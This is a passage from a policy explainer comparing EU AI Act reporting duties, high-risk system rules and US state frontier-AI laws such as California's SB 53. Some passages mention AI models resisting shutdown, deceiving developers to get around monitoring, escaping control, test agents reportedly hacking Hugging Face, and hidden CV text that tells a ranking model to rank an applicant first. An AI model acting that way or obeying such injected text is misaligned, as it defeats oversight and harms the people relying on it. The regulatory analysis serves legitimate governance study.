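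Five samples will reveal a common fault but probably not a rare one. If a fraction *p* of the runs were faulty, the chance that at least one of five random samples includes a faulty run is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. The chance is 97% if half the runs were faulty, 41% if a tenth were, and 5% if one in a hundred was. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. With 300, the chance of catching a one-in-a-hundred fault rises to about 95%, if someone reads them all and recognises the fault.

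The report must include any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, within the limits of confidentiality agreements. If no independent evaluator took part, the company has to explain why. (How independent such evaluators really are is a separate problem.)

Other parts of the report describe how the model should behave, including the topics it should refuse and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. The company must disclose whether it uses the model to develop or oversee other models. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards it intends to add. Under Measure 7.5, it must mention developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient design or written reasoning that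 has become harder for people to follow.

Small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail where their size and capacity make this necessary.

### When the reports are due

| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after the provider knows that it will |
| First safety framework | Approved within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release |
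| Model Report | By the time of release |
| Delayed Model Report | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report without delay |
| Update for a deliberate change to the model | Completed before the changed model goes on the market |
| Update for another reason, such as a serious incident | Within a "reasonable amount of time" |
| Regular update for the company's most capable models | At least every six months |

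A company must send the AI Office each updated report within five business days of approving it. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed since the last update, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. Reports of serious incidents have their own, shorter deadlines.

A Model Report can therefore reach the AI Office on the day the public gets the model. The Chapter does not require providers to wait for officials to read the report or approve the release. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act does not require regulatory approval before AI systems go on the market either. The early notice and the framework partly compensate by giving the AI Office time to ask questions before release.

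If a company uses the 15-day delay, the AI Office may have no test results for three weeks after release. The interim report contains only the justification, the decision to proceed and the wider changes in risk. The company can use the delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, which gives officials some control. But three weeks is a serious gap for a model whose parameters anyone can download and keep.

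A similar gap exists before release. The commitment to proceed only if the risks are acceptable covers development and internal use, but the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. A company could use a powerful model internally for months, perhaps to write code for its successor, without sending the AI Office a report. Officials would have the notice and the framework, but neither contains that model's test results.

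### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The AI Office receives both documents unredacted, except that a company may remove passages from a Model Report if national security laws require it to. This exception could matter a good deal for nuclear and biological risks, where some of the most informative evidence may be classified. For example, an American company might have to withhold the results that most worried its own government.

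The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment and safeguards at a high level, but need not include the evaluation results.

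In an analysis of the Chapter, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) regretted this limited disclosure, arguing that it "significantly reduces the extent of public scrutiny" of companies' safety practices.

There is a case for some secrecy, since a full account of how a model helped testers plan an attack would be useful to attackers, and companies may be franker in a confidential report. These reasons support removing particular passages, which Measure 10.2 already permits, but they do not explain why companies should have to publish even a summary only when it is necessary. The Chapter does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company will presumably decide first. Since outside experts can often spot mistakes in a risk assessment, the AI Office could reasonably argue that a summary is nearly always necessary to assess the risk. In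 support, it could cite a recital under which the Chapter should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Even the conditional duty to publish does not apply to some models. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, compared with a "safe reference model", if three conditions hold. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (quick standard tests), although the company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models that could reasonably be expected to make the new one materially more dangerous.

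The company still has to write a Model Report and explain in it why the model qualifies. But it does not have to get independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or give them free access to it afterwards. If the company can no longer rely on its reference model, it has six months to find another or meet the requirements in full.

The idea behind the exemption is sensible. If a company has already examined one model thoroughly, a weaker version of it should add little danger, and skilled evaluators can use their time better elsewhere. The definition of a reference model is more doubtful. A model can qualify because the company put it through the full assessment and reported on it. But a model that was on the market before the Chapter appeared in July 2025 can qualify without the full assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to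 think its risks unacceptable.

Small increases could also add up. The criteria do not appear to stop a company from using each new model as the reference for the next, provided it completes the assessment and files the report each time. Ten successive increases of 3% on a benchmark would raise the score by 34% in total. An official could notice this by comparing the latest model with the first.

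### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Companies decide whether to proceed by judging whether the risks are "acceptable" under what Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship, calls "their own pre-determined acceptance criteria". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with the Code, describes the relevant measure as a commitment to measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. The Chapter itself requires less than that. Its tiers must be measurable, but they measure what a model can do, so a company can comply without stating what probability of a catastrophe it accepts.

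Two companies could each estimate a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that their model will enable an attack killing a million people, an expected toll of 100 deaths a year for each model. If one company accepts risks of up to 1 in 1,000 and the other accepts no more than 1 in 100,000, the first goes ahead and the second stops, yet both have followed the Code. The company that goes ahead earns the revenue, while most of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it.

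The Chapter also doesn't limit the total risk across companies. A signatory must consider the overall systemic risk from its own model, but nobody has to add these risks up. If ten companies each accepted an independent 1-in-1,000 annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1% a year.

CSET accepts that companies choose their own level of risk, but replies that they must do so in advance, so that they cannot relax their standards when a profitable release is close. This is better than deciding case by case, but the protection is limited because a company can revise its framework at any time without asking permission. It must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

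The drafters seem to have let companies choose their own risk tiers and other criteria, within constraints. Companies must justify how these criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable, build in a safety margin, and generally use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Chapter defines as going beyond accepted best practice. Its recitals describe finding the most effective ways to make these models safe as still an "evolving challenge", and call for precaution where the science does not allow a complete assessment. A fixed numerical limit would be hard to apply when companies cannot reliably estimate the probabilities. The Chapter was also a considerable advance when it appeared. CSET judged that it went "far beyond current industry practices", and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expected it to push leading companies towards safer practices.

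These constraints affect how well a company must argue for its decision much more than how much risk it may take. The AI Office can object that a company's tests were poor or its margin too thin. If the tests were good and the company openly accepted a 1-in-1,000 risk, the AI Office would have to argue that this was too high under Article 55, and neither the article nor the Code contains a figure it could cite. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such flexibility "invites divergent interpretations and complicates enforcement". They also report concerns that several leading American providers had privileged access late in the drafting and too much influence on the final text.

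## How do the duties compare with those for high-risk applications?

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, cover the product itself, including its data, its accuracy and the control people have over it. The Act sets no numerical limit on the risk that a frontier model may pose. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 at the earliest. For now, the provider of a general-purpose model used in a recruitment tool must document the model, but the firm that sells the tool has none of the high-risk duties.

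### How an application becomes high-risk

Article 6, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One covers products already regulated by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

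A system can also be classed as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The European Commission's *Employment* page explains that these uses are listed because such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

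Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose "as specified by the provider", according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The same software could be high-risk if one firm sells it for ranking job applicants, but not if another sells it for summarising documents.

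A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and a tool that scores applicants on their likely performance almost certainly profiles them. The European Commission's draft guidance also denies the exception to a job-matching system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by February 2026, but it was still consulting on the draft in July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

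A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in a public database. Until the Omnibus, it also had to include a short summary of its reasoning in the database. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but outsiders can no longer read the summary and challenge it.

### Requirements for the product

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider makes that judgement, much as signatories of the Code do for their models.

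But Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has already set. A recruitment firm might decide that it must be 95% confident that the shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women differ by less than two percentage points. The Code does not similarly require a frontier developer to state the highest probability of catastrophe it will accept.

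Articles 10 to 15 contain the other requirements:

- **Data:** training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must look for biases and correct them.
- **Technical documentation:** the provider must write a file showing that the system meets the requirements, with at least the contents in Annex IV.
- **Logs:** the system must record events automatically. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
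- **Instructions:** deployers, the organisations that use the system, must learn how accurate it is, what can go wrong and, when appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people.
- **Human oversight:** the people in charge must be able to understand the system, override its output and stop it, for example with a "stop" button.
- **Accuracy and security:** both must reach an "appropriate" level. The system must also resist attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs written to mislead it.

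Annex IV requires far more than the Model Documentation Form. The provider of a high-risk system must explain how it developed the system, including which third-party pre-trained models it used and how it integrated them. It must also include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider of the invented model Heron might not have to document any evaluation results.

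The oversight rule also shows how far the two regimes differ. The high-risk rules require a way to halt even a CV-sorting tool, while Gardhouse and colleagues faulted the Code for leaving out emergency stops. A runaway AI agent would be much harder to stop than a CV-sorter, though, and a stop button designed for one might be useless for the other.

### Checks before and after sale

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Providers of recruitment tools carry out this check internally. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns every Annex III area except biometrics to a procedure without a "notified body", the EU's term for an officially approved outside assessor. The provider examines its own quality management and documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

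Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards (official European technical standards). Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own safety laws. Where those laws allow a standards-based self-assessment, the manufacturer may keep using it, as the European Union confirmed in the Omnibus. The Commission may extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough assessors.

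Providers of most Annex III systems must then register them in an EU database. Anyone can look up a recruitment tool there and read its purpose, a short description of how it works and its instructions for use. Police and migration systems go into a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. A public list of the software protecting power grids would help attackers, but this secrecy leaves independent experts with the least information about the Annex III systems whose failure could kill the most people.

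After sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and correct, withdraw or recall it if it does not comply. The provider must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

| | Every general-purpose model provider | Providers of models with systemic risk | High-risk system providers |
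|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties? | Placing a versatile model on the EU market; 10^23 operations as a guide | High-impact capabilities, with a presumption above 10^25 operations | An intended use in Annex III, or a safety role in certain regulated products |
| What must they document? | Design, training, data, computation and energy; a copyright policy; a training-data summary | The same, plus evaluations and adversarial tests; under the Code, a safety framework and Model Reports | The Annex IV file, risk management, quality management, logs and instructions |
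| Who sees it? | Authorities on request; downstream providers in part; the public sees the training-data summary | The AI Office, without asking if the provider has signed the Code's safety chapter; the public sees little more | Authorities on request; any notified body; deployers see the instructions; the public sees most database entries |
| Must the product meet a standard? | No | They must mitigate systemic risks, but to no fixed level | Yes, Articles 9 to 15, though many levels are only "appropriate" |
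| Does anyone check before sale? | No | No approval; signatories file a report by release, or up to 15 business days later | The provider itself for recruitment; an outside body for some biometric systems and products |
| Who enforces? | AI Office | AI Office | National authorities, or the AI Office for certain systems |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same | Same, but whichever is lower for small and mid-sized firms |

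The maximum fines hardly reflect the difference in possible harm. A company that releases a model able to help build a weapon generally faces the same maximum as one that sells a badly tested recruitment tool. The maximums differ for small companies. If two companies each had a turnover of €20 million, the one selling a recruitment tool could be fined at most €600,000, and the one providing a model up to €15 million. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so the actual gap would probably be smaller.

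The Omnibus also changed who supervises high-risk systems. If the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system, the AI Office now has sole authority over the system, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and products under EU safety laws. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and impose daily penalties until it complies. The EU did not add these powers to the separate articles on supervising models. But the AI Office may use what it collects in such an inspection for any purpose of the AI Act, so inspecting a company's chatbot might also reveal problems with the model behind it.

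### A recruitment tool built on Heron

Suppose a firm builds a recruitment tool, Longlist, on Heron to read and rank job applications for employers. The firm has written only instructions for Heron and software around it, and has not trained the model further.

Heron's provider gives the firm the information listed in Annex XII, including the broad categories of training data, and any other information the firm needs to comply with the Act. None of this shows whether Heron ranks a nurse's application fairly, and the provider has probably never tested that.

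The firm can establish a good deal by itself. It could give Longlist 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women with similar qualifications. Suppose that Longlist shortlists 20% of the men and 17% of the women. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.20 × 0.80/1,000 + 0.17 × 0.83/1,000) ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

A gap of three points is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 applications from each group, the standard error would fall to about 0.8 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence of bias. The firm can run this test without knowing anything about how Heron was trained.

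The firm can also check whether an applicant can cheat by hiding white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank that applicant first. If the trick works, the firm can filter out hidden text, but only Heron's provider can train the model to ignore such instructions.

There are other facts that the firm cannot discover itself. It can test only for problems it has thought of, and Heron's provider may have seen the model fail in other ways. If the provider replaces Heron with a new version without telling the firm, the test results may no longer hold. A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment, so the firm needs warning of changes.

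The data rules are even harder to meet. If Article 10 applies to Heron's original training, the firm would have to show that 30 trillion tokens of text were relevant and sufficiently representative for judging job applicants. It could not show this from a list of broad data categories, and perhaps Heron's own provider could not either. The firm could instead argue that it trained nothing. Under Article 10, only the test data must meet the criteria when a system is developed without training techniques. The firm could then lawfully sell Longlist, but nobody would have to examine the text from which Heron learned its biases. Relying on this exception would be a legal risk, because it seems to fit software with hand-written rules better than a trained language model.

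If Heron's provider gives the firm too little information, the firm is still responsible for Longlist and may not sell it unless it can show that the tool complies. It can test more, switch to another model, or insist on its right under Article 53 to the information it needs. It can also complain to the AI Office, which can fine Heron's provider. A national authority that cannot finish investigating Longlist because it lacks information about Heron can ask the AI Office to enforce access to it. These steps take time, and a small firm may prefer to guess at the missing information rather than start a dispute with its supplier.

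### How Article 25 shifts responsibility

Longlist's maker planned to sell a recruitment tool, but a company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without intending to. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. For products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the manufacturer becomes the provider if it sells the AI component under its own name.

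An employer that adapted a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could therefore owe everything in Articles 9 to 15. The chatbot's original provider would no longer count as the provider of that particular system, but would have to cooperate. Since the Omnibus, Article 25(2) has spelled out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- known limitations and ways in which the system fails;
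- targeted access for testing and validation.

These are much closer than anything in Annex XII to what Longlist's maker lacked. However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough. An employer that ignored that sentence would have all the duties but no right to the help.

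Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and a supplier of its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply fully with the Act. The European Union added "AI model" to this rule in the Omnibus, making clear that it covers companies like Heron's provider. It also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. The opt-out for original providers applies only to paragraph 2, so a model supplier could not use it against a customer like Longlist's maker.

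This rule seems to be the strongest legal remedy when a model provider hands over too little information, though it has weaknesses. The parties negotiate the agreement themselves, and a large model supplier can offer a small firm standard terms or nothing. The rule also applies to open-source general-purpose models, whose providers are otherwise exempt from giving documentation to downstream firms. A company that downloads such a model may never have spoken to its developer, so it is hard to see how the two would sign an agreement.

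Many products also involve more than two companies. A model may pass through a cloud platform, a firm that fine-tunes it and a firm that adds a search engine before it reaches the recruitment company. Each extra company is another place where a warning about the model's failures can get lost. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, describes real supply chains as "far more complex and dynamic" than the roles in the Act. Teichmann distinguishes four main roles: model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers.

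### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, which are mostly stand-alone software, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than in the original Act. The rules for systems that are high-risk because of product law apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and enforcing the rules without them would raise companies' costs unjustifiably.

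The chapter on general-purpose models still applies from 2 August 2025, while the three sections with the main high-risk rules have the new dates, according to the consolidated text of *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The new dates do not cover the sections on conformity assessment and registration, but this makes little practical difference, since no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

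Article 25 is in one of the postponed sections, so the clearer handover duties and their fines cannot help Longlist's maker before December 2027. Until then, the maker can rely only on Article 53 and its contract.

The delay also leaves more old systems outside the rules. A high-risk system placed on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If one unit of a product is sold before its compliance date, later units of the same type are also exempt. A power company could therefore install control software in 2027 and run it for years without the Act's requirements applying, whereas providers of old general-purpose models must comply by August 2027.

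### Catastrophes that the high-risk rules would miss

A stated purpose makes strict rules possible. An official can ask how accurately a tumour detector finds tumours, but "accuracy" has no single meaning for a model that writes poems, plans holidays and debugs code. This difference largely explains why the high-risk chapter is more demanding. It also explains why the chapter misses most of the catastrophes people associate with advanced AI.

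A general chatbot could help a terrorist group make a pathogen. If its provider sells it for office work, it is not in Annex III, so Article 9 does not require risk management for it. Article 9 does require providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only of systems that are already high-risk. It would also not apply to a general-purpose agent that breaks into hospital networks, or to a model that resists shutdown while doing research inside its developer's laboratory. The duties for models with systemic risk are the part of the Act aimed at such cases.

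Even for a high-risk system, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by supplying technical information. A recruitment firm would have little reason to test whether Longlist can explain virology, even though Heron can and a user might get Longlist to do so.

Specialised biology models fall outside both regimes. A model that only designs viruses is probably not general-purpose, and no Annex III area covers biological research. Under Article 7 in the Osborne Clarke text, the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so a new area would need new legislation. Even if one were added, the Act's exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research would probably cover many biological design tools.

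Another gap is that software that only defends critical infrastructure against hackers would not count as high-risk. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the Commission's draft guidelines distinguish safety components from cybersecurity components, and a system is a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. Software that shuts down an overheating transformer would be high-risk, but software that only keeps intruders out of the grid's computers would not, even though an attack it failed to stop could cause a much larger blackout.

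### Catastrophes that only the high-risk rules would catch

A narrow AI system could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose a company sells software that balances supply and demand on national electricity grids, using a small neural network trained only for this task. A fault during a winter storm could leave millions of people without heating and hospitals without power. The company has no duties under the chapter on general-purpose models, because its network performs only one task.

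If the software protects the physical safety of the grid, the high-risk rules would require the company to test it for such failures, record what it does and let operators override it. After a serious failure, the logs could help investigators find the cause before the same software failed elsewhere. These requirements could prevent a disaster that no Model Report would cover. But the company would still assess its own compliance, and most experts could not see its entry in a national register.

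Medical products are a similar case, because one bad update could kill many people overnight if a million insulin pumps ran the same dosing software. Medical-device law already requires extensive checks, so the AI Act would add less here than it does for electricity grids. The Omnibus moved industrial machinery out of the main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

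Such failures could be catastrophic, but a faulty grid controller or insulin pump seems unlikely to threaten humanity's survival by itself, whereas engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI plausibly could. The duties for the most capable models therefore cover the larger dangers, even though they require less of the product.

Some risks need both sets of rules. Suppose ten national grid operators each use a control system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing badly on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 1 in 10^30. If all ten systems rely on the same general-purpose model and the failures come from a shared flaw in it, the chance could be close to one in a thousand. Each system's provider might test its own system carefully and still not know about the other nine. The model's provider might know all ten customers but not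 how its model behaves in a control room. Somebody would have to combine what they know to see the shared risk, but the written agreements under Article 25 connect each customer only with its supplier.

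## What do laws outside the European Union require?

The United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to document or disclose the dangers of their models, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed state laws that do. These laws concern catastrophic risk from a few very large developers, so they cover fewer companies and fewer kinds of harm than the AI Act does. Only California's was in force in 2026.

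California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text.

### Which companies and harms SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 applies to a general-purpose model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. Heron's successor, at 2.4 × 10^25 operations, would be in the EU's systemic-risk class but would need more than four times as much computation to come under SB 53.

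Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This threshold spares start-ups a lot of paperwork, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A laboratory with billions in investment and no revenue would have to publish a short factual report at release, report incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights. It could not be fined under SB 53 for failing to publish or report, because the penalty clause covers only large developers. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need further legislation.

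Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in numbers. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
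- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than another such model. It also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and a fall in share prices does not count as damage.

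SB 53 sets a low bar for a catastrophe, at fifty casualties. An explosion that injured 60 people and an engineered pandemic that killed millions would both qualify, and the law has no higher category for the pandemic. The definition is narrow in other respects. If criminals used a model to attack hospital networks but directed each step themselves, the attack might not count, however many patients died, because there would be human oversight. The EU Code's category of cyber offence would include it. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the Code's fourth risk, harmful manipulation.

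### What the public can read

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the developer's safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

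The second public document is a transparency report, due by the time the company releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card. The public gets a summary of the results, but not the random samples of test outputs that the EU's AI Office receives with a Model Report.

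Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

California has a separate law on training data, and xAI sued in December 2025 to block it. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 is less open to that complaint because it has an exception for trade secrets.

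### What only the state sees

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office of another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made this information public, but a late change removed it from the public disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

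This duty covers models that a company never sells, which may be where a dangerous capability first appears. But it applies only to assessments the company has made, so a company that does little assessment will have little to send. SB 53 also gives the office no power to order tests or to stop a model's use.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds:

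- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

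The last kind is the most useful for prevention, because a developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt. The first is oddly narrow. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model that could help design pathogens, the developer would not have to report the theft under this heading until it led to an injury, which might be a year later.

### Whistleblowers and fines

Under SB 53, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. The company may not punish them for this or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous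 internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. The legislature dropped contractors, for example, although outside specialists may see serious problems during testing. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a breach of SB 53. But an engineer outside the safety team who reported a grave danger that broke no law would probably have weaker protection.

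Only the Attorney General can sue for fines. The legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation late in the bill's passage. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

### The company chooses the plan and must keep to it

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. A developer that ignored its own safety policy used to risk mainly embarrassment, but now it breaks the law, even if the policy is stricter than anything the state would have required.

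This gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that two independent teams will try to defeat a model's biological safeguards before release, while a rival promises only to "consider external testing where appropriate". The first developer runs short of time and releases its model after one team has finished. The rival considers external testing, decides against it and releases its model. Only the first developer has violated SB 53, even though its model was tested more.

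Publication, however, encourages companies to be specific, because customers, employees and journalists can compare a vague framework with a specific one, and the vague one looks worse. A company must also describe its thresholds and safeguards, so it cannot leave out the hard subjects altogether. The low maximum fine probably reduces the temptation to be vague, but it also reduces the pressure to keep a specific promise when a release is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

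A developer can also change its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change. It could relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 2 March and publish the revised framework on 31 March. The transparency report due on 2 March might reveal the change, but SB 53 does not clearly require the report to mention it.

California's SB 53 differs most from EU law when a company faithfully follows a poor plan. In the EU, companies have a separate duty to mitigate systemic risks, so the AI Office can argue that a company kept its promises and still did too little. California's Attorney General could object that a framework left out a required subject or that a statement was misleading, but SB 53 contains no standard for judging whether a fully described safeguard is good enough. The legislature stated its aim as "to create more transparency" and added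 that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

It is also difficult to detect when a company breaks its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more hopeful. They describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own practices and government bodies checking their claims, but they accept that California still needs to get better at evaluating models. Members of the group have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well, but not all of them are outsiders.

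### SB 53's first year

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, citing the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws in the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office).

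Ziosi and colleagues listed practical questions that California had yet to settle that month, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered, but only the legislature can change them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General do so by regulation.

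California's governor had until 30 September to sign the year's bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so any further change needs a new bill. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on 8 December that one proposal would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

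### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

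MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act uses California's test for which models are covered. Large developers' extra duties now depend on revenue, with the same $500 million threshold as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul's December 2025 announcement put the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

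New York goes further than California in two ways. Developers must notify the state within 72 hours of identifying a qualifying incident (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*), whereas California normally allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will also be able to write rules. If companies produce vague documents, the office may be able to demand more detail, within the limits of its power, without waiting for the legislature.

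On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a draft of California's SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them.

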